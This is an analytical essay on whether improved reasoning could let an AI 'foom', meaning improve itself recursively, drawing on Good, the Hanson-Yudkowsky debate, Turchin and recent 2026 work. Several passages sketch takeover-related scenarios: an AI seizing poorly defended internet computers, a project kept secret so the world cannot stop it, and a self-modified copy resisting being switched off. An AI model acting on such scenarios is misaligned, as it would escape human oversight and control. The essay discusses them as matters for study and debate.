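# Self-Improvement Through Better Thinking: Could Improved Reasoning Make an AI "Foom"?

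## What does "foom" mean?

"Foom" is an informal name for a fast, local rise in an AI's capability, driven by improvements that make further improvements easier. "Local" means the rise happens inside one system or project while the rest of the world continues at its previous pace. The word imitates a sound, and AI researchers have used it since 2008, according to *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026). Most descriptions of foom involve a machine that rewrites its own program or builds its successor. In a less discussed route, a machine might use reasoning to find better methods of reasoning, then use those to find still better ones, without changing its design. Both routes go back to an argument older than the word.

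### Good's argument

Irving John Good was a British mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass any human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.

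Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. That conclusion also requires that the process can repeat, a step Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds implicit in Good's text. People built the first machine, so a better designer than people should be able to build a better machine. The new machine is an even better designer and can improve on itself in turn.

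This is hard to fault as far as it goes, but it leaves open how large each improvement is and how long it takes. Suppose the first redesign makes the machine 10% better, the next adds five percentage points, the one after that two and a half, and so on. The machines would keep improving forever but never get more than 20% better than the original. "Unquestionably" is therefore too strong, and much of the later dispute is about the size and speed of the improvements.

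### The 2008 debate

The dispute's vocabulary comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In late 2008 they argued on their shared blog about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the gains to itself, and plans to emerge so productive that it can dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to believe in such a business plan and, if the plan is not believable, why it would be more so with an AI in place of the company. He then set out Yudkowsky's side of the case in a post called "AI Go Foom". Hanson may have coined the term "foom" himself, despite being the sceptic.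 A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *anti foom stop trying to make your cute pet name the thing* looked for the earliest use and found it in a post by Hanson from that same month.

In Hanson's summary, a machine can rewrite its source code and redesign its hardware, while people understand their own brains poorly and so change themselves mainly "by thinking new thoughts". The machine is therefore better at improving itself, and it improves faster as it gets smarter. With a large enough advantage, a single computer could go in a few days from below human level to being able to take over the world. In this version of the argument, thinking new thoughts is the slow way to improve.

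Yudkowsky's reply emphasized feedback. If a labourer pushes a wheelbarrow at constant speed, a graph of its position over time is a straight line. If the wheelbarrow's speed instead grows in proportion to the distance it has already covered, the graph is an exponential curve. An AI that spent much of its effort on becoming more efficient at having ideas would change its own curve in a similar way. Its progress would be flat below some threshold and would go "FOOM" above it.

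In a post on 1 December, Yudkowsky defined "fast" as "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" and "FOOM" as an AI getting so far ahead of everything else that it could soon deliver technology that would take humans decades. The post also sorted the workings of a mind into levels to show which ones an AI could rewrite. Ten days later he loosened the timing, saying his argument would still hold if a foom took two years. Hanson had described the claim as growth of some twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky disagreed with that description and suggested that it would take some years of work to bring an AI to the critical point, after which it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had advanced nanotechnology.

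Yudkowsky was much less willing to give up the "local" part. Hanson objected that if a two-year foom became visible after one year, the rest of the world would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that they were still talking about a local foom, and that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unprecedented. Their live debate in 2011 was mainly about concentration. As Hanson recalled, the motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had.

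### Four claims in one word

"Foom" combines at least four claims: improvements lead to further improvements, the process is fast, it stays concentrated in one system, and it ends very far above human ability. People who argue about foom often defend one of these claims and attack another, which is easy to do because one can be true while another is false.

Feedback is common and usually undramatic. Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the computer mouse and an early hypertext system in the 1960s, aiming to use better tools to make better tools. The team did create such a loop, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without having become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. In Hanson's view, the team fell short because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually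 come from a large community of builders and users. Ord likewise allows that a feedback loop in AI research might explode, only multiply the speed of progress by some amount, or fizzle out.

Fast growth can also come from sources other than feedback. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI seizes the poorly defended computers on the internet, and its resources jump by orders of magnitude. He conceded that this event "isn't particularly recursive of itself", but thought it might tip a slowly self-improving system over the threshold.

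Concentration depends largely on how easily rivals can copy. Hanson pointed out that our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other on Earth, while the gains from farming and industry were shared far more evenly. He attributed this sharing mainly to know-how leaking between groups. AI could also reach a very high end point without rising quickly or producing a single winner. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a gradual rise that leaves time to test AIs slightly below human level, with the outcome settled by ordinary political and economic competition among many actors.

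A company that finds its AI speeding up its own research has learned something about feedback, but almost nothing about whether the gains will stay in one system. Similarly, refuting the combined claim does not refute each of its parts. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* takes foom to mean a leap from the capability of one person to that of a civilisation within days or hours, and someone could reject that but still expect AI to improve AI.

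### How a language model works

The 2008 debate was largely about a program that could read and rewrite its own source code. Today's leading AI systems are language models. To judge whether one could make itself more capable by thinking, it helps to know where its thinking happens. A small puzzle can illustrate this. In how many ways can a person climb ten steps, going up one or two at a time?

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula whose output depends on billions of numbers called weights. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Before the model is used, training adjusts its weights until it predicts the training text well. After that the weights normally stay fixed, so a model could work through the staircase puzzle a thousand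 times without changing them.

The context, the text the model can read while it works, does change. At first it holds the question and perhaps some instructions. A model asked how many ways there are to climb ten steps, taking one or two at a time, may well guess wrong if it answers at once. But it can also write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before answering. It might write that there is one way to climb one step, two ways to climb two, three ways to climb three, and five ways to climb four. Each number is the sum of the two before it, because the last move covers either one step or two. Continuing the series gives 89 ways to climb ten steps. Each line the model writes joins the context and changes the probabilities for the next line, so one thought can change later ones even though the network's weights stay fixed.

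Reinforcement learning makes useful chains of thought more common. The model attempts the puzzle many times, a program checks whether each attempt ends in 89, and training shifts the weights so that the kind of text that led to right answers becomes more likely. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) credits this procedure with much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, and notes that it also makes models write at greater length. Models trained this way to work through long chains of thought are called reasoning models. Fine-tuning is the broader term for any further training that changes an existing model's weights, including training on counting problems that people had solved by hand.

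A scaffold is the set of prompts, tools, memory and code around the model that organises its work. For the staircase puzzle, a scaffold might let the model run a short program that lists every possible climb and counts them. The program would serve as a verifier, which is anything that tells good outputs from bad ones. The scaffold might also let the model save a note to a file, such as "work out the small cases first and look for a pattern", and load it into the context when the next puzzle arrives. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, point out that the model can edit much of the scaffold itself. They also stress that some improvements last longer than others, since a better answer is lost when the session ends but changes to the scaffold can accumulate indefinitely.

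### What people call RSI in 2026

The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) has largely replaced "foom" in public discussion. In 2008 Yudkowsky used it for an AI that rewrites its own cognitive algorithms, but by 2026 people were using it much more loosely. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the phrase suddenly became popular on social media after Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude was writing about 80% of the company's code.

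News articles now use the same facts to reach opposite conclusions about whether RSI has begun. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) suggested in May that RSI "may already be underway", since AI has helped to design AI for years. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* described the feedback loop as already running at Anthropic, but also stated that no AI system could build its own successor without significant human involvement. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) defined RSI as AI building better versions of itself without human guidance, and so concluded that it "isn't here yet". It added that critics see the whole milestone as a matter of coding automation.

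Companies differ in the same way. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that some count any contribution by AI to improving models as recursive self-improvement, while others count only AI that does the job fully autonomously. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, still under human supervision. Zitong Yang, a computer scientist whose doctoral thesis was on self-improving AI, told Schlak that AI-written code is not yet genuine recursive self-improvement, because people still choose which part of the code to improve and the AI is not good enough at judging its own results.

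Much of the confusion comes from conflating how much of the work the AI does without people with whether that work makes the next round of improvement easier. An AI could tune a program overnight with nobody watching and be no better at tuning programs afterward. A team of people and AIs could build a model that is much better at helping them build the next one, even with a human approving every step. Only the second case is recursive in the sense that matters for foom, where an improvement has to raise a system's ability to improve itself or its successors, not only its performance on tasks. Ord deliberately uses "RSI" for the whole range, from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. That suits a mathematical study of what feedback can do, but a reader learns very little from hearing that RSI in this broad sense has begun.

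### Better answers, better methods, better ways of finding methods

The idea that better reasoning could make an AI foom mixes together three claims, each stronger than the last. The staircase puzzle is enough to distinguish them.

The weakest claim is that better thinking gives better answers. For example, a model that writes out the small cases gets the answer 89 when it might otherwise have guessed, but the improvement doesn't last beyond the session.

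A stronger claim is that better thinking produces better methods of thinking. For example, the model saves its note about small cases and uses it on other counting problems the next week. This properly counts as improvement by thinking, because the model's own reasoning produced the method and its design did not change. But the gain may stop there, since a hundred good notes can make a model much better at puzzles without making it any better at writing notes.

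The strongest claim is that better thinking produces better ways of finding methods. Suppose the model reviews its notes, finds that the useful ones mostly came from comparing a failed attempt with a successful one, and starts writing all its notes from such comparisons. The next good method then takes less work to find, and the next improvement in how to look for methods may too. Only this claim describes a loop, in which the results of the process improve the process itself.

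## How does improving one's thinking differ from redesigning the thinker?

A person can get better at counting puzzles by learning to start with small cases. In principle, brain surgery that improved the person's memory might help too. Yudkowsky thought that an AI would need the equivalent of surgery, not just better methods, to foom. He made the case in his 1 December 2008 post "Recursive Self-Improvement", where he sorted the workings of a mind into levels.

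### Yudkowsky's five levels

The post, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, lists five levels:

- The metacognitive level is the process that builds the brain. For people this is natural selection. For an AI it is the human programmers and, after some point, the AI itself.
- The cognitive level consists of the brain's own algorithms, which do most of their work out of sight. People know what they are seeing without knowing how their visual cortex works.
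- Metaknowledge is knowledge about how to discover things, such as the methods of science and mathematics.
- Knowledge includes such things as how gravity works.
- The object level is a particular problem, such as building a bridge.

Evolution produced brains, people with those brains invented science (metaknowledge), scientists worked out a theory of gravity (knowledge), and an engineer applies that theory to design a bridge (a particular problem). Yudkowsky called the boundaries between these levels "semi-arbitrary", but he used them to explain precisely why "inventing science is not rewriting your neural circuitry". His main claim was that people have made huge improvements in metaknowledge, knowledge and solving particular problems, but have never rewritten the brain's algorithms.

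He thought people underrate the cognitive level because they cannot observe it in themselves. Someone can trace a success to a fact or a method, but not to the way their hippocampus stores memories. He suggested looking at chimpanzees to see how the circuitry can vary. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, yet people can build things that chimpanzees cannot understand. He also pointed to early AI programs that stored facts as networks of linked words. Researchers typed in large amounts of knowledge, but the programs showed almost no intelligence, which he attributed to missing algorithms.

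These comparisons are good evidence that the cognitive level matters, but weaker evidence about how far better methods can take a mind that already has good algorithms. A chimpanzee can't do science at all, so it can't show how much a creature that does science might gain by doing it better.

### Why rewriting the algorithms would close the loop

Suppose someone asks an advanced AI to write a chess program. The AI uses its knowledge and methods to write the program, and is itself unchanged. Now suppose the request is for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, and the AI's own memory runs on the existing one. The AI may approach this as another programming problem, but if it succeeds, it can install the new algorithm in itself and will then think better about the next problem, including the next redesign. In Yudkowsky's terms, the metacognitive level has become the same thing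 as the object level.

In the comments, a professional programmer asked what would make a new memory algorithm "better," since it might store memories faster but retrieve them more slowly. The programmer added that few standard algorithms leave much room for improvement. Yudkowsky answered that a sophisticated AI would know which tasks it used its memory for and could judge a change by its effect on those tasks.

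The loop matters because it adds the feedback from the wheelbarrow example. If y is the total progress so far and m is a constant, feedback changes dy/dt = m to dy/dt = my, and linear growth becomes exponential. Yudkowsky accepted that human knowledge already builds on itself this way while the brain stays roughly constant. An AI that rewrote its own algorithms would add feedback at the level that all the others depend on.

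He did not think that closing the loop guaranteed a foom. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can be applied to its own code. This makes it perhaps 50% faster the first time, but repeating the process brings no further gain. His other example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb. It improved some of the rules it used for improving rules, then stalled.

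Eurisko is hard to place among the five levels because a program's method of discovery can also be part of its machinery. Its rules of thumb for finding good rules seem like metaknowledge, the level at which people have always been able to improve themselves. Yet Yudkowsky used Eurisko as an example of a machine rewriting itself.

### Two objections

Readers of the 2008 post objected that Yudkowsky had defined the thinker too narrowly. People think with neurons, but also with language, writing, mathematics and computers, which have improved enormously. One commenter argued that anyone who looks only at the neurons will miss where the change is happening. Engineers, for instance, had been using computers to design better computers for decades. Another pointed out that brains change too. In blind people who learn braille, for example, the brain areas devoted to the fingers expand.

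In response to the point about braille, Yudkowsky said that by "constant brains" he meant brains that keep the same rules for adapting even as their connections change. Learning rewires a brain all the time, so in his view this rewiring does not count as rewriting the brain's algorithms.

Yudkowsky had already answered the point about culture and machines in the post. Inventing farming, and using the surplus food to support more inventors, is a different process from a program editing its own source code. He thought people should grant the difference before arguing about whether the two would have similar results. That is reasonable, but it only settles what to call them. Hanson replied that growth had opened up new channels for growth before, and asked how similar those cases were to this one. A week later he added that economists already had detailed models of how products improve, and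 that the parts of a mind could be treated as products. He wrote that he and Yudkowsky really disagreed about how easily the parts could be improved and how much improving them would add to a mind's productivity. Hanson was right about that, because showing that an AI could rewrite its cognitive level does not show how much it would gain.

The other objection was that knowledge and cognition are not really separable in a computer, where a program is data. One commenter suggested that they look separate in people largely because people can copy knowledge from one another but cannot copy cognition. An AI might be able to copy both. Yudkowsky had partly conceded the point in the post itself, writing that in an AI the line between knowing facts and knowing procedures is "theoretically blurred", but he thought it was often still possible in practice to tell the algorithms from the content.

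This objection makes metaknowledge look more powerful than Yudkowsky allowed, but it also gives a new reason to expect a foom. A person who discovers a better way to reason has to keep applying it deliberately, or practise until it becomes a habit. An AI might be able to build the method into itself, so a good idea about how to think could be the first step in a redesign. A commenter gave the example of an AI that learns to recognise dog breeds, traces how it does so, and rewrites the procedure as more efficient code.

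### What changes in a language model

Yudkowsky's levels fit language models only loosely. The metacognitive level is fairly easy to identify as the people who build the model and the training procedure they use. But the weights mix together, in the same numbers, what the model knows about gravity, for example, and whatever algorithms it uses to reason about it. The context can hold a particular problem, some facts, or general advice on solving problems.

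A more useful distinction is which part of the system a change alters. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sorts existing self-improving systems by whether they change their prompts or context, their stored memories and skills, their weights, or the code of their scaffolds. The table divides these categories further and adds two changes to how models are made.

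| Change | What changes | What stays fixed | Does it last? | Who chooses it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A longer chain of thought | The text in the current context | Weights, scaffold and training procedure | Only until the session ends | The model, within limits its makers set |
| Saved notes | A file that the scaffold loads into later contexts | Weights, scaffold code and training procedure | As long as the scaffold keeps loading the file | The model writes the notes; the scaffold's rules determine when it sees them |
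| A rewritten prompt | The standing instructions at the start of each session | Weights, tools and training procedure | Until someone replaces it | A person, or the model if it has permission |
| A new scaffold | The tools, the memory system, or the code that organises the work | Weights and training procedure | Until someone replaces it | Usually engineers; in some experiments the model writes the code and test scores decide what survives |
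| Fine-tuning on the model's own conclusions | Weights | Architecture and, normally, the training algorithm | Yes, though later training can undo it | The model supplies the text; people or a program select it and run the training |
| A new training algorithm | The rule by which data changes the weights | Existing models, until someone retrains them; often the architecture | In every model trained with it | Researchers, perhaps acting on an AI's proposal |
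| A successor model | Weights, and possibly the architecture, data and training algorithm | Nothing necessarily, though makers usually reuse a good deal | Yes | The developer, perhaps with AI doing much of the work |

A model can improve by thinking when its own reasoning produces a longer chain of thought, a saved note or a rewritten prompt. An engineer's prompt may help just as much, but that gain doesn't come from the model's thinking. A new training algorithm or a successor model is a redesign, even if an AI came up with the idea.

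Changes to scaffolds are harder to classify. Suppose a model discovers that good notes come from comparing a failed attempt with a successful one. It could save that advice as a note, or it could write code that runs every attempt twice and puts both results into the context. The note is an improvement by thinking and the code is a redesign of the scaffold, even though both use the same method and leave the weights unchanged. The main practical difference is that the code runs every time, whereas the model may ignore the note.

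### Fine-tuning on one's own thoughts

Suppose the model has solved a thousand counting puzzles with the help of its note about small cases. A program picks out the chains of thought that led to correct answers, and engineers remove the note and fine-tune the model on them. The model now starts with small cases without the note. It is hard to say whether the model has improved its thinking or the engineers have redesigned it.

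There is a good case for calling this kind of fine-tuning thinking, because the method came from the model's own reasoning and the architecture and training algorithm are unchanged. Practising a method until it becomes second nature also changes a person's brain physically, but we don't call that brain surgery. Yudkowsky's remark about constant brains also favours this view, since fine-tuning changes the model's connections but not the rule for changing them.

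Fine-tuning is arguably redesign because the weights hold the procedures with which the model reads, recalls and reasons. Training on staircase puzzles could change how it handles unrelated tasks. The model can reread a note and delete it if it is wrong, but it has no comparable way to look up what fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning does change the machinery that, on Yudkowsky's account, people have never been able to rewrite. Turchin (2018) also had difficulty separating learning from redesign in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*. He defined learning as gaining knowledge without large structural changes, then added that in neural networks "learning and changing its program are similar".

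Fine-tuning a model on its own conclusions, with the training algorithm fixed, is a borderline case, but on balance it makes sense to count it as improvement by thinking. The label matters less than who selects the examples and what they contain. If people choose which conclusions are worth learning, they supply much of the judgement. As with saved notes, training on puzzle solutions may make the model better only at puzzles, while training on successful searches for new methods could make the next method easier to find.

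### Turchin's levels

Yudkowsky's levels run from the process that made a mind down to the problems it solves. Turchin instead listed the parts of itself that an AI might improve: hardware, learning, code and system of goals. He divided these into about 30 smaller levels and placed better methods of thinking under learning. Ordinary learning takes in a lot of data and changes an AI's abilities slowly, but high-level learning might have dramatic effects with only a little information, such as a rule about how to make rules. His examples of high-level learning in people were logic, mathematics and Descartes' method.

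Turchin also allowed that a change in thinking could be as fundamental as a redesign. He called the main principle behind an AI's intelligent behaviour its "master algorithm", and thought replacing it would be the most radical way to improve. Some replacements might not require new code. He gave the example of a shift from symbolic to mathematical thinking, and suggested that the human mind already combines several master algorithms and can switch between them.

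Turchin judged rules about rules more promising than rewriting code for an early AI still confined to its developers' computers, which is nearly the reverse of Yudkowsky's emphasis. A program that edits its own code while running may crash. If it edits a copy, it has to test the copy and decide which version should survive, and the copy might resist being switched off. Testing also takes a lot of work. A chess programmer told Turchin that confirming a 1% improvement in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games. New rules of thought avoid the crashes and, he argued, need less testing. The claim about testing seems too optimistic. A bad rule is easy to delete once someone notices it, but a rule that makes the model 1% worse would be about as hard to detect as a chess program that is 1% worse.

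Turchin guessed that learning and rules about rules might make such an AI 10 to 1,000 times more intelligent, but he gave no derivation for those numbers. He also estimated what an AI could gain if none of its improvements helped it make further ones. If each of the 30 levels yielded a single doubling, and the doublings multiplied, the total gain would be 2³⁰, or about a billion. The total is so large because the doublings multiply, which requires the levels to be independent, but many of them overlap. For example, fine-tuning a model on solutions that used a saved note about small cases teaches the same method as the note itself, so a model that had both would not get the full benefit twice.

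He expected limits at the other end too. An AI that kept trying to improve its methods for improving its methods might never get back to a real problem. He compared this to a Soviet school of "methodology" that applied its method of thinking to itself and, by his account, produced an enormous amount of text and very few practical results.

### Does a thinker need a blueprint of itself?

Zhang and colleagues argued in July 2026 that self-improvement can compound only above an "introspection threshold". They took the idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied machines that build machines in the late 1940s. He thought that a machine below a certain level of complexity could only build something simpler than itself, while a machine above that level could build others at least as complex. He designed a self-copying machine that followed a description of itself to build a new machine,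 then copied the description for the new machine.

The software equivalent rests on Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation. It implies that for any computable procedure, one can write a program that applies the procedure to its own source code. Zhang and colleagues choose a procedure that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version. A program that does all this to itself can therefore exist. (The equation in their main text describes a program that behaves exactly like its own modified version, which would leave no room for improvement. A definition in their appendix, in which the program outputs the modified version, avoids the problem.)

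In a real AI, they say, this would require four abilities:

1. The system can build a model of its own processing.
2. It can run that model on hypothetical inputs to predict what it would do.
3. It can compare the predictions with what actually happens.
4. It can change itself to reduce the discrepancies.

The firmest part of their argument is a theorem about complete self-modification, the ability to write anything into any part of one's own code. A system with this ability can make an edit that changes nothing, which requires it to output its entire code. It cannot store a literal copy of all its code inside itself, because the copy would be as long as the whole. So it must hold a description of itself, along with machinery that expands the description. The theorem assumes that nobody outside gives the system its own code and that the system works out its edits instead of mutating at random,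 but it allows a reward signal from outside.

Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current language models have crossed the threshold. A model's weights are far too large to fit in its context, so it cannot simply read them. Experiments conflict on whether models have special knowledge of themselves. Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. Song and colleagues tested 21 models and found no such advantage.

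Improvement by thinking does not require complete self-modification, so the theorem does not apply to it. A model that saves a note changes one file. To improve its notes, it has to be able to read them and find out which ones helped, and it can do both without a description of its weights. It doesn't need to simulate itself either, because a scaffold can test the model directly by running it on a hundred puzzles with a note and a hundred without it. People similarly improved the methods of science while knowing very little about their own neural circuitry.

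Zhang and colleagues would call this kind of improvement partial. They also call Gödel Agent partial, because this experimental system rewrites the code around a language model but not the model itself. Similarly, they point out that a chain of thought gives a model a loop through its text but not its weights. But the theorem does not show that partial improvements must stop compounding. They conjecture, more broadly, that only a system with the full introspective structure can keep modifying itself recursively.

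They support it by observing that most self-improvement loops level off quickly. But we would expect the same from a model that can't tell its good revisions from its bad ones. Zhang and colleagues themselves cite a finding by Huang and colleagues that models often get worse when they revise their reasoning without outside feedback. The condition that nobody supplies the system with its own code matters for the theorem but would not stop a foom, because a developer could give a model its own weights as a file, along with tools for analysing them.

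Even improvement by thinking requires some self-knowledge. Suppose a model makes mistakes in long sums because of the way its weights represent numbers. It can save a note to use a calculator without ever learning what is wrong with the weights, but it first has to notice the pattern in its results. If it misses the pattern, thinking for longer will not help.

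## How could better thoughts change the way thinking proceeds?

Suppose a model has a hundred similar problems to solve. Each takes 60 minutes, and the model notices that it spends much of that time dealing with an awkward notation. If it takes 300 minutes to work out a better notation, and this cuts each problem to 40 minutes, the whole job takes 4,300 minutes instead of 6,000.

The model then looks for another method, which would cut each problem to 27 minutes. If this also takes 300 minutes to find, the total falls to 3,300. But the new notation might make it easier to find methods as well as to solve problems. If it shortens the second search to 200 minutes, the total is 3,200.

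| What the model does | Minutes finding methods | Minutes solving problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its old notation | 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Finds the new notation | 300 | 4,000 | 4,300 |
| Finds the notation and another method, with no help from the notation in the search | 600 | 2,700 | 3,300 |
| Finds both, and the notation shortens the search for the other method | 500 | 2,700 | 3,200 |

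Nearly all the benefit here comes from solving each problem faster. The shorter search saves only 100 minutes, which someone with exactly a hundred problems would hardly notice. But a foom depends on the shorter search, because it makes the next improvement easier.

The difference shows up if the process continues. Suppose every new method cuts the time needed to solve a problem by a third. If each search for a method takes 300 minutes, finding ten methods takes 3,000 minutes. If each method also shortens the next search by a third, finding all ten takes about 880 minutes. When every search takes 300 minutes, the model should stop after five methods, because a sixth would save only about 260 minutes on the hundred problems. When the searches get shorter, the sixth method takes only about 40 minutes to find, so it is well worth finding.

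Yudkowsky (2008) made a similar point in *Sustained Strong Recursion* with the example of a friend who never saves, then buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 interest each year. The friend is better off every year, but his income doesn't keep growing, as it would if he bought more bonds with the interest. A model that uses its notation only to solve problems faster is like the friend who spends the interest.

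Whether a method shortens the search for the next one depends on what the search involves. The figures above would fit a model that finds each method by testing five ideas, each on one problem. The search would then take 300 minutes before the notation and 200 after it, so anything that speeds up the ordinary work would also speed up the search. If most of the 300 minutes is instead spent waiting for an experiment to finish, the notation may not help at all. The next method may also be harder to find than the last. If each search needed 50% more work than the one before, that would exactly cancel the saving of a third, and every search would still take 300 minutes.

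People sometimes deliberately look for better ways to think. *The "Think It Faster" Exercise* recommends that, after solving a hard problem, people list the steps they took and the fewest steps a far smarter person might have needed, then ask which skills or principles would have let them take the shorter route. The writer had spent three days on the layout of an editing tool when a colleague found a much better design in 20 minutes. One lesson, which applies to far more than layouts, was to identify all the constraints before trading them off against each other.

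The same essay shows why this is slow for people. The writer finds that training a skill is "pretty slow and expensive", and so prefers short principles that someone can remember. Even these are easy to forget. The writer noted one day that it is best to try the simple approach first, then went straight to an elaborate one the next day. A model whose scaffold loads its notes into every session at least has the principle in its context.

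### Cascades, cycles and insight

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, described three ways in which steady effort can produce sudden gains.

In a cascade, one improvement makes a different one possible. For example, farming led to regular trade, which led to records of debts and then to writing. This doesn't require anyone to work harder, and Yudkowsky called it falling up the stairs. A model might similarly use a new notation to see that two kinds of problem are the same, and then might find a method that solves both. Yudkowsky admitted that it seems very difficult to predict what will cascade.

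A cycle repeatedly feeds the output of a process back into the same process. In a nuclear reactor, splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms, and a tiny change in how many further splits each one causes can determine whether the reaction dies away or grows. Yudkowsky expected an AI's self-improvement to be less regular, because a program cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice and has to find a new one each time. But he thought it still made sense to ask how many further improvements each one triggers on average.

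An insight, in his sense, is a piece of knowledge that reduces the work needed to solve a whole range of problems. His main example was calculus. Before calculus, mathematicians often needed a new trick to find the area under a new kind of curve, whereas afterwards a few rules covered a huge number of cases. By contrast, a search that proceeds by small useful steps can miss the general rule altogether. He imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, then to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on. Eventually these special cases cover almost everything the creatures meet, so general addition would no longer give them an advantage and they never evolve it.

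Evolution occasionally produces something like an insight. Yudkowsky's example was the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, which could make a far wider range of proteins than it was making when it first evolved. But he thought people were much better at finding insights, because they can understand what makes an idea good and apply that understanding in a different area.

Insight fits improvement by thinking particularly well, because an insight is only knowledge. A model could write one down in a note and benefit from it without any change to its weights or code. If the note made it easier to find better methods, it would start a loop. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares later included an extreme, fictional version of this in their 2025 book. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the passage, in which an AI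 has so many thoughts about how to think that they become "something of a different language".

Yudkowsky wrote in a 2008 post that major insights have often led to other insights, but "they don't quite cycle". Newton could not repeat whatever he did to invent calculus and get a calculus twice as powerful, then one three times as powerful. The notation example is therefore too regular, because every method in it reduces the work by the same third. Real insights would vary enormously in value and arrive at irregular intervals, so a long gap between them could look like the end of the process.

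A day later, in *Recursion, Magic* (2008), Yudkowsky used the idea of insight to explain why Eurisko had stalled. Lenat's program became champion at a war game without having played a human before. It could also change its own rules, moving from "investigate extreme cases", for example, to investigating cases close to the extremes. But these changes were either blind or the product of simple rules, and Yudkowsky thought the program lacked the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. On this account, the freedom to change how one thinks is of little use without good ideas about what to change.

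That is plausible, but it explains the stall only after the fact. Nobody had a measure of insight that would have predicted when Eurisko would stall. One commenter on the post drew the opposite lesson, that all insights eventually run out as Eurisko's rules did, and called the hope of ever-increasing gains a fantasy. Another asked whether there was any evidence that insight applies to understanding and creating intelligence. Calculus works because many problems about change and area have the same underlying structure. If problems about how to think better also have a common structure, a few insights could make many of them easier to solve. If they are mostly unrelated, a model will just collect useful tricks one at a time.

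Hanson asked why Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursive" for changes to mental architecture. He wrote that many important innovations widen the range of things people can usefully change, and that each addition creates more possibilities for growth. This supports the idea that a loop can run through knowledge alone. But Hanson added that changes in the growth rate had been very rare, which is a reason to doubt that such loops would usually be explosive.

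### Using a mind and improving it

An insight can lead to other insights, but that doesn't explain why an AI would keep having them. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2023), in *A Strong Mind Continues Its Trajectory of Creativity*, offered a reason. Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher, argued roughly as follows:

1. A mind far more capable than those around it cannot have copied all its understanding from them, so it must have created much of that understanding itself.
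2. Creating new understanding involves much the same work as applying old understanding to a new situation.
3. This work normally leaves traces that the mind can build on.
4. Such a mind will therefore go on improving for as long as it operates.

This argument depends mostly on the overlap between creating ideas and applying them, which Benson-Tilsen illustrated with chess. Players learn to "develop" their pieces, which means moving them off their starting squares to where they can be useful. A move that blocks the player's own bishop may still be the best one in a position because it stops an important plan of the opponent's. To see this, the player has to work out what development means in that position and weigh it against everything else. Players do this in ordinary chess, and it is also a large part of what someone would do to arrive at a better idea of development.

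Benson-Tilsen's other examples are similar. To reuse a solution, a mind has to record when it is relevant, and may have to adjust other ideas to fit it. Mathematicians kept revising the concept of a function as they used it. When a word had no symbol, scribes borrowed one from a word that sounded similar, and many such small fixes added up to new writing systems. Benson-Tilsen saw no clear line between using existing symbols and inventing new ones.

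Benson-Tilsen also compared training with evolution. Evolution produced the human brain, but science comes from human thinking and would continue if evolution stopped. Training might likewise produce a network with its own ways of learning, which would keep working after training ended. He did not think this described the AI systems of 2023. Almost everything new in them came from training, so their developers could stop the improvement by stopping the training. He doubted that stopping training would also stop a very strong mind from improving.

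Benson-Tilsen had written that a mind might conceivably do all this work and remember none of it, but that such a separation seemed "delicate" and "probably unnatural". A commenter replied that the separation might be quite easy, since neural networks already appeared to reason at length and then throw the reasoning away. Benson-Tilsen answered that people do something crucial to their intelligence when they perform certain language tasks, and that a language model does not do this even when it performs the same tasks well.

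Another commenter suggested that no current system counted as a strong mind, and that long-term memory was a natural addition. The objector agreed only in part, because memory also lets strange behaviour build up. Bing's chatbot, for example, had become less strange after Microsoft limited the length of its conversations.

The objection is strong. Benson-Tilsen's reply may be correct, but it is hard to test. Whenever a system solves a difficult problem and learns nothing from it, someone can say that it must have skipped the crucial part. To test the claim, we would need a way to identify that part without checking whether the system learned.

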